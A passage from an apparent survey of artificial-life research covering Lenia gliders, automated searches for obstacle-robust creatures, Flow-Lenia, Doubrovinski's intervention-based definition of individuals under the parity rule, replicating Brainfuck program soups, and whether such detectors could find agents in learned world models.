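A shape that travels at constant velocity v without changing has a rate of change of −v · ∇A at every point, where ∇A is the slope of the pattern. Its shape must therefore satisfy

```
−v · ∇A = target(potential) − A
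```

*The Glider Equation for Asymptotic Lenia* (2025) derives a condition for self-propelled patterns and uses it to find diverse gliders by numerical optimisation, without anyone having to spot candidates first. The condition is the continuous counterpart of Beer's requirement that a glider reappear one cell along after four steps. In the simple form above, it excludes creatures that wobble or turn, and a shape that satisfies it can still fall apart when slightly disturbed.

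Whether a non-Platonic glider counts as a real individual depends on how we interpret the simulation. If the simulation is a world in its own right, its step size is part of the rule, and a glider that needs a coarse step is as real as any other. If the simulation is meant to approximate a continuous system, the glider is a numerical error.

### Searching for creatures that survive obstacles

Localised patterns are rare in Lenia, and moving ones are rarer. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) used an automated search to look for creatures that could move through obstacles without falling apart. They placed the obstacles in a second grid layer, where a short-range rule sharply reduces any matter that gets close. A creature can detect an obstacle only through the damage to its own shape, which Hamon and colleagues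 compare to touch.

Each candidate consists of 132 numbers that specify the rule and a starting pattern of 40 by 40 cells. The search proceeds as follows.

1. Try 40 random candidates and record where each one's centre of mass is after 50 steps.
2. Choose a target position, usually a little further away than any position reached so far.
3. Take the stored candidate that came closest to the target and, in most rounds, mutate it.
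4. Improve it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all its numbers in the direction that reduces the error. The error is the difference between the final state and a disk at the target position.
5. Test the result on 20 random obstacle layouts, and store it with the position it reached.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been 120 rounds.

Obstacles appear only in the far half of the grid, in a new random layout each time. Early targets therefore require only movement, while later ones also require getting through the obstacles.

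After the search, Hamon and colleagues classified the results with automatic tests. They call a pattern an "agent" if it neither vanishes nor spreads out and remains a single coherent lump for longer than the training runs. A moving agent must also travel a minimum distance. A sensorimotor agent is a moving agent that survives more than 95 percent of 50 runs. Each run lasts 2,000 steps and has 24 obstacles, one of which is always directly in the agent's path.

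They compared ten runs of the search with a random search that used the same number of simulations, about 117,000.

| | Guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Moving agents | 486 | 30 |
| Sensorimotor agents | 261 | 20 |

The guided search stored 1,600 candidates, of which 486 were moving agents. Success varied greatly between the ten runs. Two produced 183 of the 261 sensorimotor agents, and one produced none. Choosing targets evenly across the grid reduced the number of moving agents to 110, and replacing gradient descent with random mutation gave far worse results. Creatures trained without obstacles were faster in open space but much less robust, especially to moving obstacles.

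The guided search was much better at finding creatures that move, but the ones it found were no more likely to be robust. Two-thirds of the moving agents from random search passed the obstacle test, compared with 54 percent of those from the guided search.

### What the creatures survived

Hamon and colleagues then ran 45 further tests on the ten fastest robust creatures, under conditions that the search had not included. The creatures nearly always survived with up to 48 obstacles, but fast-moving obstacles often killed them. They survived when only a random subset of cells updated at each step, and they tolerated a lot of noise in the cells and in the starting pattern. Most also worked at larger and smaller scales, though some died when shrunk to 15 percent of their size.

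With 24 to 42 fixed obstacles, the ten best creatures from random search, the ten best from Chan's catalogue and the creatures from the guided search all survived 97 to 100 percent of runs on average. The guided search's creatures were faster, averaging a speed of 1.94 among obstacles, compared with 0.53 for random search and 0.34 for the catalogue, and they coped better with moving obstacles. The comparison covers only creatures that had already passed the basic obstacle test, and many of Chan's gliders die on hitting an obstacle. But it shows that a slow pattern found without any training on obstacles can survive fixed ones as well as a creature optimised for them.

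Some creatures also remained separate individuals when several shared a grid, although all their cells followed the same rule and the search had trained each creature alone. Hamon and colleagues suspect that training against excessive growth produced a rule that stops growth near any extra matter, including another creature's.

These tests work on a grid of 256 by 256 continuous cells, which is far too large for an integrated-information search. Unlike Gaul's definition, they do not require a border of dead cells of a certain width. But they only determine whether a simulation contains a creature. One would need another method to find out which cells make it up, or which of two creatures survived a collision. Hamon and colleagues acknowledge that several of their analyses are empirical estimates or subjective, and suggest that future work apply formal definitions such as those of Krakauer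 and Biehl.

### Matter that cannot vanish

Lenia is hard to search largely because matter can disappear or fill the grid. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) prevents both by keeping the total mass constant. It calculates growth as Lenia does, but treats it as a measure of how attractive each place is. Matter then flows towards more attractive places, unless it is already too dense.

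```
flow = (1 − α) × (slope of attractiveness) − α × (slope of density)
α    = (density / critical density)ⁿ, capped at 1
```

The rule moves each cell's matter along the flow, spreads it over a small square, and divides it among the cells the square overlaps, in proportion to the overlap. Suppose a cell holds 2 units of matter, the square is one cell wide, and the flow carries it 0.3 of a cell to the right. Then 1.4 units stay in the cell and 0.6 move to its right-hand neighbour, so the total is still 2 units.

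Almost all the patterns that form under this rule are localised, even with random settings. This makes a creature easier to delimit, because one can look for a lump of matter surrounded by empty space. The mass of an isolated lump also stays constant, so any change means that it has lost matter to its surroundings or gained matter from them. In ordinary Lenia, a creature's mass can change without any matter entering or leaving.

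Because the update determines how much matter each cell sends to every other cell, a researcher could also calculate what fraction of a creature's matter came from any region at an earlier time. This would not settle whether the creature is still the same individual, since metabolism replaces a bacterium's molecules while the bacterium remains the same individual.

Plantec and colleagues also let matter carry some of the rule's settings. When matter with different settings arrives in one cell, the cell adopts one set at random, with larger amounts of matter more likely to determine which. Creatures with different rules can then share a world, and one species can convert another's matter to its own. The settings identify a creature's species but may not distinguish it from other members, which can carry identical settings. Plantec and colleagues discuss how to measure fitness in such worlds,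 but leave open whether there is any notion of an individual in them.

### A vision-language model as the judge

Another way to automate the search is to replace the human observer with a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images paired with text. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) introduces ASAL, a method that does this. A model such as CLIP converts any image or phrase into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and gives similar embeddings to an image and a phrase that describes it. A user types a description, and ASAL adjusts a simulation's settings until the embeddings of its frames are close to the description's embedding.

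ASAL can also search for simulations that keep producing new things over time, or for a varied collection that covers what a type of simulation can do. The paper reports previously unseen creatures in Lenia and in Boids, a simulation of flocking. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends ASAL with a second model that generates each new target description, so a person no longer has to write them all.

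The detector still depends on human judgement, because its embeddings come from images that people have described. A high score means that a frame resembles what people tend to describe in those words, so the method may overlook a creature that looks unfamiliar. The score also applies to a whole frame, so it doesn't outline a creature or track it from one frame to the next. Hamon and colleagues instead count a creature as successful if it lasts and stays in one piece, whatever it looks like.

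### Hiding part of the world

A creature's behaviour may be better evidence of agency than its appearance. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) tests four of Chan's moving creatures in worlds where parts of the grid are hidden. Each cell leaves hidden cells out of its average and divides by the share of the kernel's weight that falls on visible cells.

Suppose one of Orbium's cells has a potential of 0.15, which is ideal for growth, and 20 percent of its kernel's weight falls on empty ground. Hiding that ground raises the potential to 0.15 / 0.8 = 0.1875. With Chan's settings, the cell's growth drops from +1 to −0.87. For that cell, hiding the region has the same effect as filling it with matter at the average density of what remains visible. The test therefore also disturbs the creatures physically, so they are not reacting purely to missing information.

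Cool and colleagues also needed a way to decide whether a disturbed creature was still the same kind of creature. They list its nonzero cell states from highest to lowest and compare the list with a typical one for that creature. The distance is the average difference between entries in the same position. For example, the lists 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 differ by 0.067 on average. Moving or turning the creature hardly changes the list, but scrambling its cells wouldn't change it either, so the measure does not strictly identify a shape. Cool and colleagues found that it reliably separates the outcomes they cared about, such as an intact creature, an empty grid and an explosion.

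To set the threshold, they took 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed creature and used the largest distance from the typical list. A disturbed creature has recovered if its average distance over five consecutive frames is below this threshold. It is dead if its mass falls below 0.01. Otherwise, it has exploded or turned into something else. A creature can take a very different form for a while and still count as recovered. Beer's rule for the glider is stricter and counts any disruption of the glider's network as death.

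Cool and colleagues started each of the four creatures in 360 directions in each of ten environments. Three of them tended to turn away from hidden regions, a behaviour the researchers call agnosiophobia, or fear of the unknown.

| Creature | Response to hidden regions | Effect of a small hidden patch on its body |
|---|---|---|
| O2u (Orbium) | Turns away, most reliably when it approaches at an angle | Lethal at the centre of the front edge and into the core |
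| K4s | Skirts the edge, or changes shape and leaves in the opposite direction | Lethal in a few places, with large turns from places just in front |
| K6s | Mostly travels along the edge | Never lethal, though a few places cause explosion or a change of form |
| S1s | Usually dies | Lethal along most of the front |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which they permanently hid a three-by-three patch of cells at each position on each creature's body. Patches on the right generally made a creature turn left, and vice versa. The positions that caused the largest turns were next to the lethal ones. Large turns occurred only after long recoveries in which the creature became badly distorted, but many such recoveries produced little turning.

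Cool and colleagues explain this by treating a creature as an attractor, a set of states to which the system returns after a disturbance. The rule is the same in every direction, so a creature can recover its shape but end up with a different heading. This helps it avoid something only if the disturbance turns it in a useful direction. S1s can also face any direction, but disturbances rarely turn it before they kill it. Cool and colleagues cannot yet predict from a rule which creatures will turn away, and they tested only four creatures with one kind of disturbance.

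### Steering by small pushes

In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Their program, CARL, takes a Lenia grid as input and can add or remove a little matter in a small disk at each step.

In the first task, CARL earned more reward the closer it kept the total mass to a target and lost some for each action, so it lost the least by creating a pattern that maintained itself. Cvjetko and colleagues then left the grid alone for 5,000 steps and counted a success if some mass remained but less than 10 percent of the grid's capacity. CARL did better than simple strategies such as adding matter whenever there was too little. For large targets, it often made several creatures whose masses added up to the right total. The test would count the whole group as one success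 because, unlike the test Hamon and colleagues used, it doesn't check for a single lump.

In the second task, a new version of CARL steered existing creatures in a chosen direction. The score is the cosine of the angle between the creature's movement and the target direction, so 1 means the creature moved exactly in the target direction and 0 means it moved at a right angle to it.

| | Directions used in training | New directions |
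|---|---|---|
| Creatures used in training | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| New creatures | 0.91 | 0.76 |

CARL learned to push a creature briefly and then stop, because the creature kept its new heading. This supports the idea that a creature can change heading and remain the same creature. With CARL handling the pushes, a person could guide a creature through a maze, although collisions with walls sometimes destroyed it. The person or the program sets the goal in this experiment, so the creature's response to steering is not evidence that it has a goal of its own.

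### Stability or agency

Hamon and colleagues treat robustness to unfamiliar conditions as an indication of how much agency a creature has. But their survival test mainly measures whether a pattern keeps its form, and a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl is also stable. Francis Heylighen defines goal-directed behaviour as convergence to an attractor, and he excludes the ball by requiring that a flow of energy keep the system far from equilibrium. Cool and colleagues object that this requirement would also exclude Lenia's creatures, which have no energy. They prefer to place the ball, the creatures and human beings on one scale, and they suggest that a creature's goal may be to persist as a recognisable pattern.

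The occlusion experiments provide some evidence that the creatures do more than stay stable. K6s survived every small patch but turned only weakly, while Orbium had lethal spots but avoided hidden regions best. Surviving a disturbance and steering away from it are therefore different abilities. Gaul's objection to the glider, that it has no spare behaviour for avoiding destruction, is also weaker for Lenia creatures. They can change heading and remain the same creature, and Orbium starts to turn before a hidden region reaches its body.

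This partly meets Di Paolo's requirement that an agent regulate itself to stay away from the limits of its viability. The evidence is weaker for large turns, which happened only when the disturbance had pushed the creature close to destruction. The creature's shape and the rule also determine which way it turns, and Cool and colleagues note that it could have turned towards the danger.

A harder test would be whether a creature responds differently to the same contact depending on what happened to it before. Hamon and colleagues propose worlds in which creatures need food to survive, or need memory to anticipate disturbances. In the second case, a creature would have to store the memory in its own shape, because Lenia's rule uses only the current state of the grid.

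## Replicating patterns and the problem of exact copies

Once patterns in a simulated world can replicate, some of them will be exact copies. Two exact copies have the same cells in the same states, so they score the same on every measure of content. An observer who knows the state of one also knows the state of the other. A method that joins regions sharing a lot of information would therefore treat the pair as one thing, even though damaging one copy leaves the other unchanged.

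Doubrovinski, in his preprint of 24 November 2026, uses this difference to define individuals. Two toy worlds show why he needs to intervene in a system as well as observe it. In both, each cell in a row holds two bits. In the frozen world, neither bit changes. In the sliding world, the first bit stays put and the second moves one cell to the right at every step. Suppose the first bits hold the same pattern at two distant places, and all the second bits are zero. Nothing changes in either world, so the two runs are identical. If an experimenter then overwrites both bits in each cell of the left-hand copy, the right-hand copy in the frozen world is unaffected. In the sliding world, the new second bits move right and eventually reach it.

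A definition also has to measure how much of a disturbance passes from one cell to the next, because a record of which cells affect which is not enough either. Suppose each cell holds eight bits and determines the next state of its right-hand neighbour. In one version the neighbour receives all eight bits, and in the other it receives a single bit, which is 1 if the number of ones was odd. The same cells affect each other in both versions, and some starting patterns produce the same run in both, but only the first version passes on a disturbance intact.

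### Shortest programs and lineages

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but almost no string of a million coin tosses has a program much shorter than the string itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. The conditional version, K(x given y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it can also read y. If x and y are exact copies, this is close to zero, since the program only has to repeat its input.

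Doubrovinski uses Kolmogorov complexity to connect regions through time, with a threshold of k bits. Because Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single string, whereas entropy requires an ensemble, he can work with one run.

- A step links a region to another region one time step later. Every cell in the new region must depend on a cell in the old one, and every cell in the old region must influence a cell in the new one. The cost is the larger of K(new given old) and K(old given new), so it counts both what the new region adds and what it loses.
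- A region transmits to a later one if the later one reveals what an experimenter wrote into the earlier one. The test considers every possible filling of the earlier region and holds its surroundings fixed. For at least three-quarters of the fillings, k extra bits must be enough to recover the filling. Another program of at most k bits must be able to locate the later region.
- A region is separated from a later one if, for at least three-quarters of the fillings, the later region contains at most k bits of information about the filling.
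- A lineage is a series of regions, one for each time step, in which every step costs at most k and every region transmits to all the later ones.

Lineages belong to the same individual as long as disturbances can pass between them, and the individual splits when they no longer can. Doubrovinski applies this to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one at a time and later build a second ship from the old planks. While the old planks are still in place, damage to the ship affects both later ships, so there is one individual. Once the old planks have been removed, damage to them affects only the reassembled ship, so there are two individuals. On his account, there is no further fact about which ship is the original.

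If the threshold k is close to zero, almost nothing qualifies as a lineage. If k is as large as the number of bits a region can hold, the extra bits can specify the whole filling, so transmission becomes trivial and everything merges. A split that holds over a wide range of k is robust, and Doubrovinski treats the width of that range as a degree of individuality.

### A square that becomes four

His main example is the parity rule. A cell is live at the next step if an odd number of its four orthogonal neighbours are live now, and dead otherwise. This extends the rule of the pupils and their hats to a plane. The frames below start with a two-by-two square with three live cells.

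```
step 0    step 1    step 2
......    ......    ..#...
......    ..#...    ..##..
..#...    .##...    #...#.
..##..    .#.##.    ##..##
......    ..##..    ..#...
......    ......    ..##..
```

After two steps, the grid contains four exact copies of the original. Each live cell can be treated as sending a signal along every two-step walk. Two signals that reach the same place cancel, because a cell becomes live only if it receives an odd number of signals. Right-then-up cancels up-then-right, and the four ways of going out and back also cancel. The remaining walks are straight and end two cells away in each of the four directions. Applying the same argument to the two-step rule gives copies at a distance of four after four steps, and so on for every power of two. For a square of side q, the copies no longer overlap once the number of steps is a power of two and at least q.

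At other times the copies are scrambled, but each of the four outward-moving squares still contains the whole parent. In the right-moving square, the outermost column is always an exact copy of the parent's right-hand column. Each column further in is a copy of the parent's corresponding column with some cells flipped, and the flips depend only on the columns outside it. One can therefore recover the parent column by column, working inwards.

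Doubrovinski proves that these four squares are lineages and that the parent, one individual at step 0, is four separate individuals from step q onwards. A disturbance spreads by at most one cell per step, up, down, left or right, and by step q the squares are far enough apart that a change to one can never catch up with another. The result holds for every threshold between a small constant and roughly q², the number of bits in the parent square. He does not calculate the constants, so the theorem guarantees little for small squares.

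The theorem also leaves open whether there are individuals besides these four. Doubrovinski searched by computer with q = 4 and found sixteen squares at step 12 that each determine the parent. Four copies exist at step 4, and each produces four more in the next eight steps. By step 16 only four remain. He has proved that at large powers of two every region that qualifies as a descendant lies at one of the four fronts, but it is still a conjecture that the number of individuals stays at four throughout.

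Doubrovinski requires a descendant to contain the parent's information, be connected, and be close to the smallest possible size. The connection requirement rules out what he calls a chimera, such as half of the right-moving square combined with the complementary half of the left-moving one. Together, these halves have as many cells as the parent and contain all of its information. This chimera resembles Biehl's half a glider with half a distant block, except that here the two halves add up to a whole. The size requirement rules out regions that join the halves with a thin path of cells.

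### Why no square is special

The split starts from a parent square that someone chose. To test whether the rule itself singles out any square, Doubrovinski defines a form of autonomy that resembles a Markov blanket but relies on intervention. A region is autonomous if disturbances inside it fully reach a later region, while disturbances in a ring of cells around it have almost no effect there. For a parent of side 4, whose copies hold 16 bits, he calculates how many bits leak from the ring into the right-moving square.

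| Step | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring one cell wide | 2 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring two cells wide | 8 | 16 | 16 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Nothing leaks at steps 8, 16, 24 and 32, because the ring has moved along with the square and surrounds the copy. At step 5, an experimenter who controlled only the two-cell ring could write any content at all into the square. (By Doubrovinski's definition of distance, a one-cell ring has no corner cells and would leak nothing at step 4, so the figures appear to describe square rings with corners. The zeros hold either way.)

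These figures are the same for every four-by-four square in every run. Under the parity rule, the effect of a disturbance is added to whatever would have happened anyway, so it does not depend on what was there before. A square of empty space leaks exactly as much as the parent does. The measure therefore cannot single out the parent, and Doubrovinski concludes that the parity rule has no preferred individuals.

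Picking out some regions over others would require a rule with real boundaries. If a membrane is made of ordinary cell states, most of the fillings in the test destroy it. If its cells never change or influence anything, the wiring alone determines what is inside. Doubrovinski therefore thinks the membrane must repair itself. One of his open problems is to find a rule in which such membranes provably select the regions they enclose.

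### Beyond the parity rule

The preprint does not work through any pattern from the Game of Life, and a simple one, the block, suggests that its definitions would work poorly there. A block occupies a two-by-two square, which can be filled in 16 ways. On an otherwise empty grid, the 11 fillings with two or fewer live cells die at the next step, and the five with three or four live cells become a block. The outcome shows only which of these two groups the filling came from. Recovering the filling in three-quarters of cases takes log₂ 11, or about 3.5, extra bits, when the square holds only 4. The block, though durable, thus transmits almost nothing about what happened to it. A pattern that repairs damage also loses the information about that damage, whereas the parity rule preserves every difference at its fronts.

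The definitions are also hard to apply. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and a compressor gives only an upper limit because a shorter program may exist. Doubrovinski shows that transmission and separation mostly reduce to counting how many fillings lead to the same outcome, which is possible for small regions. The cost of a step and the cost of locating a region do not, but his proofs avoid this problem because they need only upper limits.

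He compares his framework with four others on seven conditions. "Regions not given" means the method finds its own candidate regions. A question mark means he could not settle the point from his reading.

| Condition | Doubrovinski | Information theory of individuality | Ay and Polani's information flow | Integrated information theory | Autopoiesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates exact copies | yes | ? | yes | yes | ? |
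| Allows contents to turn over | yes | no | not applicable | no | yes |
| Represents splits and mergers | yes | no | not applicable | no | ? |
| Same result if cells or states are relabelled | yes | partly | partly | partly | ? |
| Uses both information and intervention | yes | no | yes | yes | ? |
| Works on a single run | yes | no | partly | partly | yes |
| Regions not given | yes | partly | no | yes | yes |

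Doubrovinski takes his transmission and separation tests largely from Ay and Polani's measure of how much a later variable depends on values that an experimenter sets. He calls the entries in the table provisional and says they are not a ranking. His own column is all "yes" because he designed the definitions to meet these conditions. The last entry for autopoiesis is generous, given Biehl's objection that Beer starts with a glider already picked out.

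Independent checking matters more than usual for this preprint. Doubrovinski states that he proposed the main ideas and directed the revisions, while Claude, Anthropic's AI model, formulated the definitions, proved the results, ran the calculations and wrote the text.

### Replicating programs in a soup

The parity rule itself does all the copying. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns that do their own copying. Their "primordial soup" starts with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programs use an extended version of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language, in which 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each epoch, the simulation pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as one program and separates the halves. Some instructions copy bytes, so programs can overwrite themselves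 and each other. The simulation does not reward programs for copying themselves.

"Computational Life" (Agüera y Arcas et al., 2024) uses a measure called high-order entropy to detect a change in the soup as a whole, because searching it for replicating strings would take too much computation.

```
high-order entropy = entropy of single bytes − K(soup) / number of bytes
```

The estimate of K comes from a standard file compressor. A soup of random bytes has 8 bits of entropy per byte and the compressor can't shorten it, so the score is zero. If the soup is filled with copies of one program made of 64 different bytes, the entropy is log₂ 64 = 6 bits per byte. The soup compresses to almost nothing, so the score is close to 6. A soup of zeros also scores zero, because its entropy is zero.

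Every byte also carries a tag that records when and where it entered the soup. A copying instruction copies the tag along with the byte. A soup starts with about 8 million different tags. Normally the number falls slowly to about 3 million, but when replicators take over, it drops suddenly and a few tags dominate. In one run, the first replicator could be traced through its tags to a particular program around epoch 2,355.

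Each row below covers 1,000 runs.

| Type of run | Epochs | Runs in which replicators took over |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, 0.024 percent mutation rate | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random start, no mutation, fixed pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random start | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random start plus one hand-written replicator | 128 | 22% |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other, and that random starts and mutations are not enough to explain them. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, no replicators arose even after billions of executions. The shortest replicator they wrote by hand in that language was 60 bytes long, and they suspect this length is part of the reason none arose.

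Every run in the last row of the table started with a working replicator, yet in 78 percent of them the high-order entropy score did not show it within 128 epochs. The score detects takeovers, and a replicator can appear and die out without taking over.

In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) follow up this work from the same Google team with a direct test of whether a single program replicates. They join the program to random bytes, run the pair, take the new contents of the second half, and join those to new random bytes. After five rounds in several independent chains, they count how many bytes still match the original program and how many agree across chains. A program counts as a replicator if the lower of the two counts is at least 48 of the 64 bytes. The test doesn't require an exact copy because some replicators don't copy their unused bytes. Each chain has an odd number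 of rounds so that the test also catches replicators that reverse themselves each time.

With this test, the soup produced its first replicator after an average of 2.5 million interactions, or 5 million programs tested. In a soup of the original size, that would take only about 38 epochs, although the test used a slightly different version of the language. The researchers then compared the soup with generating programs at random.

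| Source of programs | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Soup with interactions | 5 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can place the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. The researchers chose these mixtures knowing what a replicator needs, so the comparison favors random search. But even when they mutated only 1 byte in 200 at a time, about as slowly as interactions change the soup, the last mixture needed 1.9 million programs. They therefore dispute the earlier conclusion that interactions are an especially good way to find replicators. Interactions still matter for spreading replicators, since a program cannot take over a soup without interacting with others.

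These experiments mostly avoid the problem of exact copies, because each program has its own 64-byte slot and a researcher can count the slots. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replaced the slots with a single tape of 65,536 bytes, replicators still arose, but nothing marked where one ended and the next began. Tags don't solve this, because two copies of a program carry the same tags. Tags also don't show which program did the copying, only where each byte came from. If a program copies its neighbour's bytes over its own, the tags will trace those bytes to the neighbour, even though the neighbour didn't copy them.

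### Criteria for self-replication

Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) argue in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* that replicating programs carry out only part of their own replication. The interpreter that runs the programs supplies the machinery, so a program copies only its own description. Von Neumann's machine, in contrast, includes its builder in its own pattern of cells and has to construct a new builder for each offspring.

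Edward Moore proposed the simplest criterion. He counted a pattern on an empty background as self-replicating if, for any number k, there is a time when the grid contains at least k separate copies. Every non-empty finite pattern meets this criterion under the parity rule. For example, a parent pattern of side 4 has 4 copies at step 8, 16 at step 12 and 64 at step 28. A single live cell that spreads like a stain also meets it. To exclude such cases, Smith later required the pattern to be capable of universal computation, while Lohn and Reggia required it to change shape. Smith's requirement also excludes Langton's loops, 86-cell patterns that copy themselves from an internal description but cannot run arbitrary programs. Cotler and colleagues count these loops as non-trivial.

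Their own condition is deliberately weak, because they offer it as necessary but not sufficient. A pattern must go through at least two different states in successive steps, and the number of places where this sequence occurs must grow without limit. Rotated or reflected copies count, and individual copies may die.

Read literally, the condition still seems to count the spreading stain as self-replicating. The pattern could be a single cell that is dead at one step and live at the next. If every dead cell beside a live one comes alive, the edge of the stain contains more copies of this pattern at each step. The condition still works for its main use, proving that a certain automaton has no self-replication, because an automaton that fails a weak test also fails every stricter one.

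That automaton is a row of cells with moving "heads" that read and write like the head of a computer. A single head can carry out any computation. Each head leaves arrows showing which way it went, and halts if it meets another head or another head's arrows. No head can get past the starting positions of its two neighbours, so nothing can spread and the number of copies of any pattern stays limited. The ability to carry out any computation therefore does not guarantee the ability to reproduce, contrary to what many researchers had assumed.

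Intervention can also help to separate patterns that replicate from rules that copy any pattern. *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026) describes an automated search for replicators. The search flags a rule if the number of connected patterns keeps rising or the same pattern keeps recurring, repeats the check over a longer run, and then deletes one cell from the seed. The worked example is a known replicator in HighLife, a variant of the Game of Life in which a dead cell with six live neighbours also comes alive. The intact seed grew from one pattern to eight, while the damaged one stayed at one. Under the parity rule, deleting a cell would change the copies but not stop the copying.

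*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, Doubrovinski's companion preprint, goes further and looks for the parts that carry out reproduction. In von Neumann's design, one part builds a machine from a description and another copies the description. Offspring inherit changes to the description but not to the machinery, because the parent builds their machinery anew from the description. An experimenter can therefore tell the description from the machinery by disturbing each in turn. An object is a self-reproducer if it multiplies, has both a description and machinery, has machinery that can be decoded from the description, and stops producing copies of the description when the machinery is removed.

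Under the parity rule, copies inherit every change to the parent, so the parent has no copying machinery. Doubrovinski proves that his definition excludes both rules that copy every pattern and the spreading stain. Whether it includes von Neumann's machine, the case that any definition should get right, depends on hypotheses that he states but has not proved.

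## Whether these methods could find agents in learned world models

People wrote the rules of the Game of Life, Lenia and the soups of replicating programs. A world model is instead a neural network that learns from examples to predict how an environment changes. Its rule is spread over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The survey *World Models* (2026) traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a control system a second module that predicted future inputs from past inputs and actions. He and David Ha later trained policies, which are rules for choosing actions, inside an environment generated by such a model, then transferred them to the original task.

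Running a trained model forward produces a simulated world, which may contain imitations of the people, animals or programs in the training data. A method that can find a glider might also find these imitations.

### What a detector would have to work with

A world model suits a detector well in some ways. A researcher can run the model many times from the same state, with or without one number changed, and record every hidden value, meaning the intermediate numbers the network computes to make its prediction. The researcher can also start it from states like those in its training data, which are a less arbitrary choice than random grids.

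The hidden values are harder to use than cells. Dreamer, a series of models for training policies, predicts the future as a list of hidden variables. If these variables have no locations, they have no neighbours to inspect and no distances between them. Each variable also follows its own formula, so samples cannot be pooled across variables as Lizier and colleagues pooled them across cells, which all followed the same rule. This leaves only one sample per variable at each step.

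Markov blankets work no better. If a model has 512 hidden variables and each depends on all 512 at the previous step, the blanket of any one variable contains all 512 at the previous step, all 512 at the next and the other 511 at the same step. It therefore doesn't separate one group of hidden variables from the rest.

The predicted video frames do have spatial locations, but in a model of this kind they are only a readout of the hidden variables, which determine the next step. Erasing a creature from a frame therefore has no effect on what happens later. Other models use their own output as input. Genie, which generates interactive environments, turns video into a sequence of codes and predicts the next codes from the earlier ones. The table shows which of the methods' inputs each kind of model could provide.

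| Method | Input it needs | From hidden values | From predicted frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer's and Gaul's process networks | Every possible neighbourhood and its outcome | Only if each value has a place and few possible settings | Yes for the Game of Life, but video has too many cases |
| Local causal states, storage and transfer | Many samples from places that obey one rule | Only in layers that treat all places alike | Yes, with pixels as cells |
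| Biehl's integration score | Probabilities of patterns over many runs | Yes, after sorting values into bins | Yes, for small patterns |
| Krakauer and colleagues' measures | A division into system and environment | Yes, for any division someone proposes | Yes, for any division someone proposes |
| Integrated information | The response to every possible state | Yes, for a handful of variables | Only if the model reads its frames back in |
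| Doubrovinski's lineages | Regions to overwrite, with a notion of distance | Only if the values have places | Only if the model reads its frames back in |
| Beck and Ramstead's moving labels | Measurements of many small elements over time | Yes, with each variable as an element | Yes |
| Hamon and colleagues' survival test | A lump of matter on an empty background | Only if the values have places | Yes, if the background is plain |

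Interventions raise a further problem in learned world models, because they can put the network in states unlike those in training. The rule of the Game of Life gives the correct next state for every grid, including one set by hand. A network also produces an output for every setting of its hidden variables, but training connects that output to the environment only for settings like those that came up in training. Integrated information gives all possible states equal weight, so for a large model the result would depend mostly on states where the output has no such connection.

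### A network that learns the Game of Life

The Game of Life would make a good test, because researchers know where its gliders are. One could train a network to predict the next grid, apply a detector to its hidden values, and compare the result with the gliders on the grid.

The smallest standard network for the Game of Life has 25 weights, which Springer and Kenyon set by hand in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life* (2020). The network computes three hidden values for every cell.

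```
A = max(0, live neighbours + 0.1 × own state − 3)
B = max(0, live neighbours + own state − 2)
C = max(0, B − 10 × A)
```

C is 1 if the cell will be live at the next step and 0 otherwise. For a dead cell with three live neighbours, A is 0 and B is 1, so C is 1. With four live neighbours, A is 1 and B is 2, so C is 0. A last layer pushes the result close to 0 or 1.

Training rarely finds these weights. Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks of each size on a million random grids and counted a network as successful only if it predicted every cell correctly. Of the smallest networks, 4.7 percent succeeded. Networks had to be at least three times as wide before more than half succeeded, and four times as wide to predict two steps ahead in one go. For three to five steps, some networks succeeded, but fewer than half did even at 24 times the minimum width. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained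 Machine Learning* (2024) reports that no network of the minimal design learned to predict three or more steps ahead.

Neural networks can now learn a single step of the Game of Life with little difficulty. In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) changed the function that hidden units apply to their inputs. None of 16 minimal networks learned the rule with the usual function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, as in the formulas above. When each unit instead applied a quadratic function with adjustable coefficients, all 128 networks learned it, with only 29 adjustable numbers each. A network counted as having learned the rule if it correctly predicted every cell in 304 test grids, some of which contained hand-picked gliders.

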